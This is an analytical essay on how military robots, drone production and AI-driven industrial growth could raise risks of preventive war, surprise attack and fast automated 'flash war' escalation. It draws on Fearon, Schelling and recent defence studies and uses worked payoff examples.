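A permanent half share of the province would be worth 0.5 to each side, and both would prefer it to war. The rival might sincerely offer that split, but next year it will be able to demand more.

This state attacks if its chance of winning is due to fall to about 43% within one round of bargaining, so it can tolerate a loss of up to 6.7 percentage points per round. A round is the time until the two sides can renegotiate, here a year. The total loss matters much less. If its chance is due to fall from 50% to 20%, the state never attacks when the fall takes ten yearly steps of 3 points, but attacks at once when it takes four steps of 7.5 points. More frequent talks hardly help. With monthly rounds, the rival can hand over only a month's worth of the province at a time, so the limit is about half a point a month, or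 6 points a year.

The speed of a build-up matters here in a way it did not in Richardson's model, where tripling every coefficient left the ceilings unchanged. A shift in power that can be peaceful over ten years can cause a war if it happens in four.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to a state that is about to develop far more capable AI than anyone else's. If that state then gained a decisive lead, no other country could punish it for breaking its earlier treaties. The essay adds that a state can use satellites to count an adversary's equipment but not to see what its algorithms do. Robots raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A rival can photograph a drone factory without knowing how good next month's software will be, so bluffing and broken promises are both concerns.

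### Why robot forces can shift the balance quickly

A crude way to connect these odds to numbers of robots is to assume that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined force. This ignores terrain, skill and any defender's advantage, but it gives a sense of scale. Two states with equal forces each have a 50% chance. If one force stays the same size while the other grows by 31% in a year, the first state's chance falls to 43%, the tipping point in the example. At that rate, a force doubles about every two years and seven months.

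Ordinary armies rarely grow that fast, partly because their equipment lasts. An army that keeps its tanks for thirty years has about thirty years' production in its depots. If it doubles its tank output, its fleet is only about 3% larger a year later, and an equal rival's chance of winning drops by less than one percentage point. Small drones may be out of date within a year, so a drone force is roughly one year's output. Doubling production then doubles the force within a year and lowers the rival's chance of winning by 17 percentage points. The short life of drones limits the size of the force, but it also makes the balance more volatile. It also lets the rival catch up just as quickly, provided it has the factories and does not attack first.

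### Drone production and general-purpose robots

Ukraine made about 4 million drones and other robotic systems in 2025, according to *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence* (2026), a commentary by Andreas Urbanski for RUSI, a British defence institute. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, puts the number at nearly 5 million. The figures probably differ because the sources count different things as drones. Ukrainian officials reported roughly 2 million for 2024, so Ukraine about doubled its output in a year, using human workers and many imported parts.

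Russia publishes less, but President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that the country had made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. Most were small. In 2025, Russia attacked Ukraine with more than 50,000 of the larger Shahed-type drones, which can reach cities far behind the front.

The United States is far behind both. In November 2025 the army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, told Reuters that the army was buying about 50,000 drones a year and wanted at least a million within two or three years. Fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 systems ordered under a Pentagon drone initiative had arrived by mid-2026.

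For China, we have only an estimate of capacity. Urbanski repeats a widely cited claim that its civilian drone factories could, if ordered to, produce nearly a billion armed drones a year. That would be about 200 times Ukraine's output, and every drone would also need explosives and a battery, so the claim is best read as meaning a very large number rather than literally a billion. China's hold on components is better established. It makes between 90% and 98% of the permanent magnets used in drone motors and robot joints.

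China also leads in general-purpose robots, which can switch to new tasks with new software. Chinese companies had close to 90% of the world market for humanoid robots in 2025. Unitree and AgiBot each sold more than 5,000, while all American makers together sold fewer than 500. Humanoid sales are still small compared with the 295,000 conventional industrial robots that Chinese factories installed in 2024. American factories installed 32,200 that year.

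The new machines' abilities are uneven. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that they can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Language models can already direct robot arms and fly drones. Yet AI-driven robots fail at nine out of ten everyday tasks, according to a Stanford count that Urbanski cites. Factories need less versatility than homes do, so a robot that fails in a kitchen may still do well at one workstation.

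Some people regard a robot workforce as a potential army. RethinkX's *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army* (2026) argues that a warehouse robot could take up security or combat support after a software update, without recruitment or boot camp. It concedes that fighting would also require weapons, tougher hardware and secure communications, which are substantial requirements. Urbanski expects the machines that fight to be aircraft, boats and four-legged robots, and in February 2026 a state-linked Chinese company showed a robot dog carrying four anti-tank missiles. But these machines use many of the same motors, batteries and sensors as civilian robots. A country with ten million worker robots would find it hard to prove that it could not convert their factories to make weapons, and even harder to promise credibly that it never would.

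### Robots that build robots

The supply of human workers now limits how fast any country can expand its factories. New machines are little use without workers to run them, and a workforce takes decades to grow. If robots could do all the work, including building more robots, that limit would disappear. Researchers call the resulting growth an industrial explosion.

Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast a system of mines, power stations, factories and robots could copy itself. The estimate uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries. They can be used to calculate how much steel, power, machinery and construction it takes to copy the whole system, and then how long the system needs to produce that much. For example, if a system worth $100 billion makes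 another $100 billion worth of the same things in one year, beyond replacing what wears out, it doubles yearly.

This is close to Binder's answer. A fully automated economy using 2017 methods could double its output roughly every year if it reinvested everything, and every 20 months if it reinvested half. Allowing for construction time, it would still double in well under two years. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

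Binder's estimate assumes AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and no other new technology. Growth would also start more slowly, because few of the necessary robots and machine tools exist. Total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two more to double again. Robot production would rise much faster, from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

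Davidson and MacAskill, researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, consider far faster growth in *When will AI transform the physical world*. They discuss a progression from human labour directed by AI, to machines that reproduce themselves, to manufacturing that places individual atoms, as well as a case for output that doubles every week. At that rate, a side with a month's head start would have about 20 times its rival's output.

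The following table applies the crude rule to these forecasts, assuming that only the rival has the technology, that its forces grow at the same rate as its industry, and that the declining state's forces stay the same size. Fighting now is worth 0.40, as before.

| Time the rival's force takes to double | Declining state's chance of winning after a year | Best peaceful deal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
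| 4 years | 46% | 0.42 | Wait |
| 2 years | 41% | 0.38 | Attack |
| 20 months | 40% | 0.37 | Attack |
| 1 year | 33% | 0.31 | Attack |
| 1 week | Almost nil | 0.10 | Attack |

Even the slower forecasts for full automation are enough to create a motive for war. Weekly doubling times add little to that motive, since a state that would attack over a yearly doubling already has reason enough. They would mainly shorten the time it had to act.

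Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production. On the crude rule, this cuts an otherwise equal rival's chance of winning to 20%, as in the worked example. The growing state might also look harmless at first, because to grow as fast as possible it would put its output into factories rather than weapons. A rival has most to gain from attacking then, while the state's present strength has barely changed but its future strength is rising sharply.

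### What could slow the shift

Scarce minerals do not stop growth in Binder's calculation, because mining is only about 1% of output and even a large rise in its cost has little effect. But using input-output tables means assuming that suppliers are willing to sell, and magnet suppliers might not be. Since 2025, China has tightened its export controls on rare earths, the metals in the strongest magnets. Urbanski reports that delays nearly stopped production lines at German car-parts suppliers and halted production of Tesla's Optimus robot. Other countries can build magnet plants, but until those are finished, a robot boom outside China will depend on China's permission to export.

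The United States and its allies have similar leverage over chips, though it seems weaker. China cannot buy the newest Nvidia chips, but its developers have responded by making models that need less computing power, which also suits small drones. Chips can also reach countries that their makers do not supply. Russia's autonomous drones, for example, contain Nvidia modules. China also has an advantage in energy, having added about 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States.

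An army also needs time to make use of what the factories deliver. In *Comment on Scharre*, written in late 2024, Gross recalled that the US Army's Future Combat Systems and the Coast Guard's Deepwater programme both failed because they were too complex. Both tried to join many vehicles, sensors and weapons into a single system, as a large autonomous force would have to do. Gross also expected a major war to speed up the process. Germany led in military technology at the start of the Second World War, but the United States led by the end because of the science and industry it already had.

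Some improvements need very little integration. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, said on ChinaTalk's podcast, in *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, that an average Ukrainian drone pilot hits the target 15% to 20% of the time. He said that with software guiding the last stretch, the rate rises above 80% after about half an hour's training. A fleet that hits four times as often can hit as many targets as one four times as large, so software could shift the military balance faster than building more drones.

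But software is also easier to copy. In the same conversation the host, Jordan Schneider, suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown a rival model could follow within about three months. If both states' forces double yearly and one starts three months late, the leader is never more than 19% ahead. On the crude rule, the follower's chance of winning drops to 46% and stays there, so it waits. It would attack instead if the delay were longer than about four and a half months. Factories are harder to copy than models, so a state that is three months behind in software might be five years behind in making magnets.

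The country that leads in software may not lead in manufacturing. Urbanski credits the United States with a real advantage in software for autonomous machines and China with the advantage in making them. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to advanced AI and still win the industrial one. If the United States expects manufacturing to decide the race and China expects software to, each will think it is the one in decline.

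### Studies of preventive attack

The closest research concerns advanced AI in general rather than robots. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, examines three scenarios in which a state might attack over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Burdette and Demelash judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and thought states more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

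According to Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, the RAND study considers the expected shift in power, the effectiveness and drawbacks of different ways to prevent it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The odds of preventive war are highest when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if the change will be quick and the first state to get there will stay ahead.

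In the worked example, a monopoly can create a similar motive for war. A state with sole access to new software might have an 80% chance of winning today and expect 50% once its rival has copied it. Fighting now is worth 0.7 to this state, while the best peaceful deal is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. It can tolerate its chance of winning falling by only 3.3 percentage points a year, half as much as a state with even odds can. A state that already expects to win most of the province is hard to satisfy with concessions, because its rival has little more to offer. Easy copying may therefore tempt the leading state to attack, although it reassures the state that is behind.

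Both calculations assume that an attack would succeed. An attack on a robot industry might fail, because the workshops that assemble drones are small, numerous and easy to move. Ukraine doubled its drone output while under Russian bombardment. Large chip plants, magnet plants and power stations are easier targets, but destroying them would probably mean a general war.

Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official, told ChinaTalk that a strike to stop AGI rests on three assumptions: that AGI is a finish line, that coming second is worthless, and that the attacker can see what to hit and when. He doubted all three, and added that starting a war with no crisis already under way has little precedent. The idea of a finish line is even less convincing for robots, since a state with a million drones gains something from another thousand but crosses no special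 threshold. The third assumption is more plausible for robots, because a drone factory is easier to find than an algorithm.

Nuclear weapons weaken the motive further. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, Fearon argues that no swarm of drones, however capable, makes it safe to invade a country that can still hit the invader's cities with nuclear weapons. An industrial lead therefore does not make conquest possible, just as America's much larger economy does not let it overthrow North Korea's government. In the worked example, suppose nuclear weapons guaranteed the declining state a third of what is at stake, whatever happened to its robots. The best peaceful deal would then be worth at least 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, and that state would gain nothing by attacking. War against a nuclear-armed target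 also brings greater losses. If the losses from fighting rose from 0.1 to 0.4, one year of full concessions would be worth as much as war, and no shift in power, however fast, would make an attack worthwhile.

Fearon's argument is persuasive for the United States and China, as long as each trusts its nuclear forces to survive an attack. It is much less reassuring about rivals without nuclear weapons. Fearon himself mentions Azerbaijan, whose early lead in drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

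Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, points out in another chapter of the collection that leaders also act on beliefs that may be wrong. He thinks deterrence is most likely to fail against attacks too small or too ambiguous to provoke a large response, such as sabotage, hacking or the killing of key engineers. He also doubts that China would necessarily want to stop American progress by force, since it might do better to let the Americans go first and steal the results. The motive for preventive war may therefore lead mostly to actions short of war.

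Governments can reduce the motive for preventive war by making decline less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter an adversary's new weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. For robots, this might mean stockpiling interceptors and spare magnets and dispersing factories. These measures would improve a state's chances in a later war and so give it more reason to wait.

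An embargo on magnets or chips slows a rival's growth and seems safer than bombing, but it risks pushing the rival into decline. If an embargo halved a state's drone production, and its drones lasted only a year, its force would shrink by half within that year. This would shift the balance as much as if the other side's force had doubled.

Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that went to war out of strategic desperation. Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of the American fleet's size at the end of 1941 to about 30% in 1944, because the United States had begun a huge shipbuilding programme. On the crude rule, Japan's chance of winning would have dropped from 41% to 23%, an average of 6 points a year, which is close to the limit in the worked example. In the summer of 1941 the United States also cut off the oil the Japanese fleet depended on, partly to restrain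 Japan, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

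## Crisis stability: robots and the fear of surprise attack

Japan went to war in 1941 because it expected to be weaker later, but its success on the first day depended on surprise. American commanders in Hawaii feared sabotage and had parked their aircraft close together so a few guards could watch them. Japanese pilots destroyed nearly 190 aircraft, most of them on the ground. Forces that an enemy can destroy before they move endanger peace even if neither side is in decline or wants a war, because each has to wonder whether the other will attack first.

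### Schelling's burglar

The American economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), asked whether fear alone could lead two states to attack each other. In the version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) starts with a man who hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and finds an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But each may think the other is about to shoot, and each knows the other may think so too, so either might fire in self-defence.

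Now replace them with two states. Peace is worth 0 to each. If one strikes while the other waits, the attacker loses 20, since even a successful war does the attacker some harm, and the other loses 100. If both strike at once, each loses 60. Peace is the best outcome for both, so neither has a reason to attack unless it expects an attack.

Suppose one state thinks the other will strike with probability p. Its expected payoff is −60p − 20(1 − p), or −20 − 40p, if it strikes, and −100p if it waits. Striking is better when −20 − 40p > −100p, or when p is above one third.

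If the state protects enough of its force that being struck while waiting costs only 70, the threshold rises to two thirds.

| Chance that the other side strikes | Strike | Wait, if being struck costs 100 | Wait, if being struck costs 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −24 | −10 | −7 |
| 33% | −33 | −33 | −23 |
| 50% | −40 | −50 | −35 |
| 67% | −47 | −67 | −47 |
| 80% | −52 | −80 | −56 |

Schelling expressed the rule as a comparison between two mistakes. In this example, attacking a state that would have stayed peaceful leaves the attacker 20 worse off than waiting. Waiting when the other state attacks leaves a state 40 worse off than striking at the same time. Attacking is therefore the better choice when the probability that the other state will attack is above 20/(20 + 40), or one third.

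Schelling found that two calculating players will either both attack or both wait, and that their suspicions of each other do not keep growing until one of them shoots. Suppose both know there is a 10% chance that either will attack through accident or madness. That is below the threshold of a third, so both wait, and each can see that the other will wait. If one side's chance is 40%, the other should strike, and the first side, expecting this, should strike too.

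Fear does build up when the players react by degrees, as nervous people do. Warning systems can have the same effect. A radar crew may take a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull, and a crew told to miss fewer bombers will raise more false alarms. A frightened state therefore becomes likelier to attack by mistake, which frightens its rival into doing the same. Let each side's chance of attacking be 5% plus some fraction of the other's chance. If the fraction is one half, both settle at 10%. If it is 0.9, they are heading for 50%, but on the way they pass one third, and from there each prefers to attack deliberately. (Software could run through these rounds in seconds.)

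A state can therefore gain by making its enemy harder to surprise. Schelling compared the two sides to business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

### First-strike advantage and offence dominance

First-strike advantage is how much better it is to strike first than to be struck first. In the example, this advantage is 80 points, the gap between −20 and −100, and it shrinks to 50 when the state protects its force. The offence-defence balance is different because it does not depend on who moves first.

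Attacking can be easy even when striking first brings little advantage. Two states might have robots that nobody can find and that could ruin the other's power grid. Each state might lose 95 units if it struck first, and 100 if it struck second or both struck at once. Neither can defend itself, but neither gains much by hurrying, because the other will retaliate anyway. Schelling illustrated the point with the gunfight of the Old West. The revolver let either man kill the other, and the situation was tense because whoever shot first would probably live. If both were certain to survive long enough to shoot back with a steady aim, there would be little point in drawing first.

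Drones may favour the defender on the ground, as in Ukraine, but a warehouse full of them burns easily, so a side may still gain a lot by attacking its enemy's warehouses first.

### How robots could reward the first strike

Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to make a planned surprise attack more tempting. The attacker would risk few of its own people, the weapons would be cheap, and a swarm could overwhelm a defence by arriving from many directions at once. They concede that none of these factors is radically new by itself, and base their argument on the combination.

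Small robots are also easy to hide. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with drones it had smuggled into Russia in lorries. Ukraine said it used 117 drones. Human pilots controlled them through the Russian mobile-phone network, which autonomous drones would not have needed.

Saturation favours offence, since an intact swarm can overwhelm a defence whether it attacks first or second. It can also favour striking first, because a swarm caught on the ground can lose a larger share of its effect than of its drones. Suppose each side has 300 drones and can shoot down 100 at a time. An intact swarm gets 200 through. If a surprise attack destroys 200 on the ground, the victim has only 100 left to send in reply, and the enemy can stop them all.

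But larger numbers may not always favour the attacker. Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, discusses Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's model of cyber weapons, in which a build-up by both sides first helps attackers and later defenders. Drone swarms could follow the same pattern if defenders eventually have enough interceptors to leave no gaps.

A surprise attack could also target the people who would order retaliation. Altmann and Sauer note that a very small drone can carry a few hundred grams at most, which would do little damage to a bridge but could kill a minister or break an antenna. In the payoff example, if the death of its leaders raised a state's loss from being struck from 100 to 140, the state would strike once it put the chance of attack above 20%. Israel opened its war with Iran on 13 June 2025 with air strikes and with drones that its agents had hidden in Iran, and it killed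 several of Iran's top commanders that day. The killings hurt Iran badly, but it fired missiles at Israel the same evening and kept firing them until the ceasefire on 24 June.

How well such an attack works depends partly on how centralised the victim's systems are. According to Grauer, Jacquelyn Schneider argues that crises are less stable when states rely on centralised information networks that an enemy can attack, and more stable when both sides have diffuse ones. Michael Haas, a researcher at ETH Zurich, says in The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a robot fleet that depends on a few exposed centres to load its missions would invite an early attack on those centres.

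Haas doubts that robots on alert in their bases would tempt an enemy to attack any more than comparable weapons with human crews do, and thinks designers could avoid weaknesses such as exposed programming centres. But if robots are much harder to find and defeat once activated, the enemy has a reason to destroy them beforehand. Their owner, knowing this, has a reason to activate them early, and the enemy may then activate its own.

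Speed adds to the pressure to strike first. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird argues that a state facing machine-speed weapons will fear suffering decisive losses before its leaders can respond. It may attack rather than risk having to retaliate with only its surviving forces.

*Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a talk summary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that Horowitz, who doubted the case for a preventive strike over AGI, has studied both speed and the loss of human control over battlefield choices. In Grauer's account of Horowitz's 2019 article, speed could encourage a first strike, but uncertainty could discourage one, because a government may not trust its own weapons to work or know what rules the enemy has programmed into the weapons that would retaliate. *Risky Business*,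 from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, cites a similar point by Horowitz, that fighting at machine speed can mean losing faster as well as winning faster.

Doubt of this kind can do a lot to deter a first strike. If a first strike has only an even chance of working, and failure brings a loss of 60 instead of 20, the average loss from striking first is 40 and the threshold rises from one third to one half. However, Horowitz (2026) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that people often overrate a new technology at first. A government that overrated its swarm would believe it had a first-strike advantage when it did not.

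### Fewer casualties and unknown attackers

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) examines how autonomous weapons would change five hypothetical crises. Two are mainly about casualties. In one, a dictatorship with good air defences threatens a refugee camp, and the American president is considering air strikes. Stealthy autonomous aircraft could attack without putting pilots at risk, which makes it easier for the president to threaten strikes and to carry them out.

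In the other, an American fighter with four autonomous escorts flies through airspace that China claims. A Chinese drone comes so close that one escort classifies it as a threat to the fighter and rams it, being too near to shoot. Both governments protest and send more patrols. Leys thinks both would be less likely to escalate than if a pilot had died. He compares the American outcry when Iran detained ten sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction that December, when China seized a US Navy underwater drone. But governments may send robots where they would not have sent pilots, so such crises could become more common, though each would be less dangerous.

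The payoff example shows why reducing the losses from war can be a problem even if robots don't increase the advantage of striking first. Suppose using robots reduces each side's losses by 10 points in every kind of war. A side now loses 10 points if it strikes first, 50 if both strike, and 90 if it is struck while waiting. The first-strike advantage is still 80, but the threshold drops from 33% to 20%. This effect should be small between states that can bombard each other's cities, since soldiers' lives would be only part of what they stood to lose.

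Robots may also leave doubt about whether anybody meant to attack. In another of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish military jet carrying politicians. Russia blames a possible fault in its autonomous targeting, and nobody can check. The United States, which has promised to defend Turkey, could accept the explanation and avoid a war. "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb", Leys writes. He adds that leaders might still retaliate to show that their commitments are serious. A state that attacked on purpose could also use this excuse, so it will probably become less credible if governments use it often.

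The victim may not know which state attacked. A robot has no pilot to capture, its parts may be sold commercially, and one that flies without a radio link gives off no signal to trace. If a state expects to escape blame, so that its loss from striking first is 5 instead of 20, it will strike once the chance of being attacked exceeds 11%.

A third party could exploit this doubt. Schelling cites the political scientist Arthur Lee Burns on wars that an outsider provokes with an attack of unclear origin. Suppose two states are in a crisis and a third party's drones kill one state's defence minister. If that state's government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival sent the drones and is about to attack again, the probability is above the one-third threshold and the government strikes the rival.

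Anonymity helps an attacker less in a war than in a murder. Few states could send enough robots to disarm a rival, and the victim would usually already be in a dispute with one of them. Wreckage also gives investigators evidence, and an attacker that wants concessions has to identify itself. Even when governments suspect someone, they don't always act on it. In September 2025 unidentified drones closed Copenhagen airport for several hours. Denmark's prime minister said she could not rule out Russia, Russia denied involvement, and Denmark did not retaliate. Restraint was easier in this case because the drones had done no damage.

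### Robots that are hard to destroy

A large force can be very hard to wipe out. Schelling showed this for missiles, assuming that a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. To reduce the force to that level, an attacker needs about 200 missiles against a force of 200, about 800 against 400, and about 2,400 against 800. An arms race can therefore make a crisis safer, as long as each new weapon is a separate target.

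Robots get this protection only if their owner spreads them out. Suppose a force has 10,000 drones, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the drones sit in ten warehouses, forty missiles, four for each warehouse, will leave only 625 drones on average. If they sit in 1,000 vans, ten to a van, the same result takes 4,000 missiles. The attacker also has to find the vans. If it locates only 600, at least 4,000 drones survive. Vans give only partial protection, because a weapon with an even chance of hitting one still destroys five drones on average. An attacker using cheap weapons would destroy drones worth more than the weapons it fired at any vans it could find.

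Horowitz describes how difficult it would be to find mobile nuclear launchers. An attacker has to track them all at once across a large country, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they drive away. A van full of drones is even harder to pick out, since it can look like any other van. So the concealment that helped Ukraine surprise the Russian air bases also protects a force held in reserve. A lorry of short-range drones is a first-strike weapon when it is parked next to an enemy's air base, but at home it is a reserve that the enemy will probably miss. Concealment gets in the way of arms control, as Schelling saw, because inspectors who can confirm that the weapons have not moved also have the locations needed to target them.

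Cheap robots are also quick to replace. At its 2025 production rate of nearly 11,000 a day, Ukraine could replace 10,000 lost robots in less than a day. Fast replacement is less reassuring for a small state whose capital is an hour's drive from the border.

Supporters of autonomous weapons also argue, Altmann and Sauer report, that machines have no instinct for self-preservation and so can delay returning fire. A soldier who sees a muzzle flash may have to shoot or die, whereas an army can risk losing a $500 robot while somebody finds out what happened. But a government that doesn't mind losing one robot may still fear losing 10,000 at once, so its willingness to wait depends on keeping them dispersed. In 1960 Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, asked for forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

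### Choices of design and basing

Horowitz thinks nuclear-armed states will take fewer dangerous risks with AI if they trust their forces to survive an attack, though he stresses that there is no empirical evidence yet to settle the wider argument. If the same holds for robot forces, stability depends heavily on what governments buy and where they keep it.

Crisis stability depends partly on the choice of what the robots can attack. Schelling distinguished weapons that lose most of their value if their owner waits from weapons that lose nothing by waiting. A drone built to hunt other drones in their depots is the first kind, because the depots will be empty once the war has started. An interceptor has nothing to shoot at until the enemy's drones are in the air, so its owner has no reason to hurry.

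A robot's endurance also affects crisis stability. A small quadcopter can fly for about half an hour. A government that launches a swarm of them as a precaution must soon attack, land them or lose them, and an enemy that sees them take off cannot tell which it will do. The government faces no such deadline with robots that can sit on the ground or the seabed for months. Horowitz notes that uncrewed aircraft or submarines with long endurance might survive better than ones that must often return to base, where an enemy can find them.

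Robots based near a border can threaten the other side's forces at short notice, and replacing soldiers with them can weaken deterrence. Leys imagines the United States replacing its troops in the Korean demilitarised zone with robotic sentries. Those troops could not stop an invasion alone. They deter one because North Korea knows that killing them would bring America into the war, and destroying sentries would not have that effect. South Korea might then trust America's promise to defend it less and build more weapons of its own. Robots that fight beside the soldiers would avoid this. The United States could instead program its robots to attack North Korea automatically once enough troops crossed the line, and to ignore any order to stop. That would restore the deterrent, but a computer fault or a large military exercise could then start a war.

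Patrols need rules for when they meet. Horowitz suggests an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the one the United States and the Soviet Union made for their navies in 1972. The new agreement would give governments a forum to share information about the machines they deploy, which might have helped after the collision over the South China Sea.

The hardest choice is how much contact to keep with robots after sending them out. A submarine that never transmits is difficult to find, so it can safely wait, but its owner may not be able to call it back. Leys's last scenario begins when an American autonomous aircraft mistakes a Chinese radar for a threat and fires. Both machines are destroyed, along with the records that might have explained why. In the war that follows, the United States sends out autonomous submersibles with orders to sink Chinese warships, then loses the satellites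 it needs to communicate with them. Two weeks later the two sides agree a ceasefire, but the United States cannot recall the submersibles. One of them sinks a Chinese cruiser, and China breaks off the peace talks. A timer that sent each submersible home after ten days would have prevented the sinking, but if the Chinese navy had learned of the timer, it could have stayed in port until the ten days were over.

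## Flash war: escalation faster than human decisions

The submersibles in Leys's last scenario did their damage two weeks into a war that people were trying to end. In a flash war, the damage would begin much sooner, because automated systems would react to each other and escalate before anyone could intervene. Two governments might find themselves fighting even though neither had chosen to or saw an advantage in striking first.

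### From a false alarm to a battle

Suppose two warships from rival navies shadow each other 2 km apart during a crisis. Each carries 100 small attack drones that fly at 40 metres a second. An attack could arrive within a minute, so both captains have set their drones to launch automatically, two for every enemy drone that takes off. The software takes half a second to detect a launch and respond. The first ship's software then registers sunlight glinting off a wave as a launch.

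| Seconds after the glint | Launch | Drones in the air |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | First ship sends 2 | 2 |
| 1.0 | Second ship sends 4 | 6 |
| 1.5 | First ship sends 8 | 14 |
| 2.0 | Second ship sends 16 | 30 |
| 2.5 | First ship sends 32 | 62 |
| 3.0 | Second ship sends 64 | 126 |
| 3.5 | First ship sends its last 58 | 184 |
| 4.0 | Second ship sends its last 16 | 200 |

After four seconds both decks are empty, and no drone has flown more than 140 metres. Each captain learns that the enemy launched and that their own ship responded. Both reports match the ships' records, which each show the other ship launching first. The two governments hear a few minutes later, when sailors are probably already dead. People on each side then decide whether the skirmish becomes a war, with records showing that the other side began it.

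The navies could not have rehearsed this, because each can test only its own software and not its rival's. Altmann and Sauer argue that nobody can work out in advance everything two swarms might do to each other. In a real encounter, other things besides a glint could also cause alarm, such as a malfunction or a sudden turn by the other swarm to avoid a collision.

The exchange grew because each launch drew a reply twice its size. If the rule had been one drone for every two detected, and the glint had looked like eight launches, the first ship would have sent four drones, the second two and the first one more. The exchange would then have stopped, even with equally fast software. Under the original rule, slowing the software to one reply an hour would have given people more time to intervene, but if nobody had, the ships would still have launched everything within eight hours. As in Richardson's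 arms races, growth depends on the product of the two sides' reactions, here 2 × 2.

Two booksellers on Amazon set off a slow version of this kind of escalation in 2011. Both used software to price an out-of-print biology textbook, and the biologist Michael Eisen worked out the rules from the daily prices. One seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the second set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, so each round raised both prices by about 27%. The price climbed for weeks, reaching $23.7 million before one of the sellers intervened. As Altmann and Sauer note, this did no harm because nobody bought the book.

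### The 2010 flash crash

The term "flash war" comes from the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell to nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. More than half of that drop happened within a few minutes. By the end of trading, the index had regained about two thirds of the loss.

American regulators traced the start to one fund, which was selling 75,000 futures contracts (in effect, bets on the level of share prices) worth about $4.1 billion. Its software was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within milliseconds, bought some of the contracts and began trading them back and forth with one another. This raised trading volume, so the fund's software sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders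 traded 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. Some shares had meanwhile sold for a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices.

The crash shows that automated systems with sensible rules can drive each other to a result nobody wanted, but it is much less helpful as a guide to stopping them. The exchange could halt everyone at once because every trader had accepted its authority, and rival states have no such authority over them. Paul Scharre made this point on the 80,000 Hours podcast, saying that war offers no good way to call a timeout. Stopping alone is also more dangerous in war, because a ship that does so may be sunk, whereas a trader loses only some business, and a sinking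 can't be reversed the next day the way a trade can be cancelled.

Trading programs also interact far more often, millions of times a day, and Altmann and Sauer reported in 2017 that small crashes and interventions still happened daily. Rival swarms may meet rarely, so their designers would have few minor accidents to learn from before a major one.

The closest military cases date from the invasion of Iraq in 2003. American Patriot batteries, which can fire automatically at incoming missiles, mistook two friendly aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Horowitz attributes this to false confidence in the system for telling friend from foe. During the same campaign, an American F-16 pilot's instruments warned of a hostile radar, and the pilot fired a missile at it, but the radar belonged to a Patriot battery. In each incident a false alarm led to an attack, but no one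 fired back, because everyone involved was on the same side and soon found out.

### Where decisions are the bottleneck

In the example, the software decides in half a second, but the drones still need 50 seconds to cross the water. Altmann and Sauer estimate that communication adds a delay of up to a few seconds and that people need a few minutes to think. The next table assumes people take three minutes and shows how much time that leaves before various weapons arrive. The speeds and distances are round numbers.

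| Attack | Time to arrive | Time left after a three-minute decision |
|---|---|---|
| Missile flying low over the sea, first seen at 20 km | 1 minute 7 seconds | None |
| Small drone from 10 km | 4 minutes 10 seconds | 1 minute 10 seconds |
| Long-range drone from 500 km | 2 hours 47 minutes | 2 hours 44 minutes |
| Armoured column from 100 km | 5 hours | 4 hours 57 minutes |

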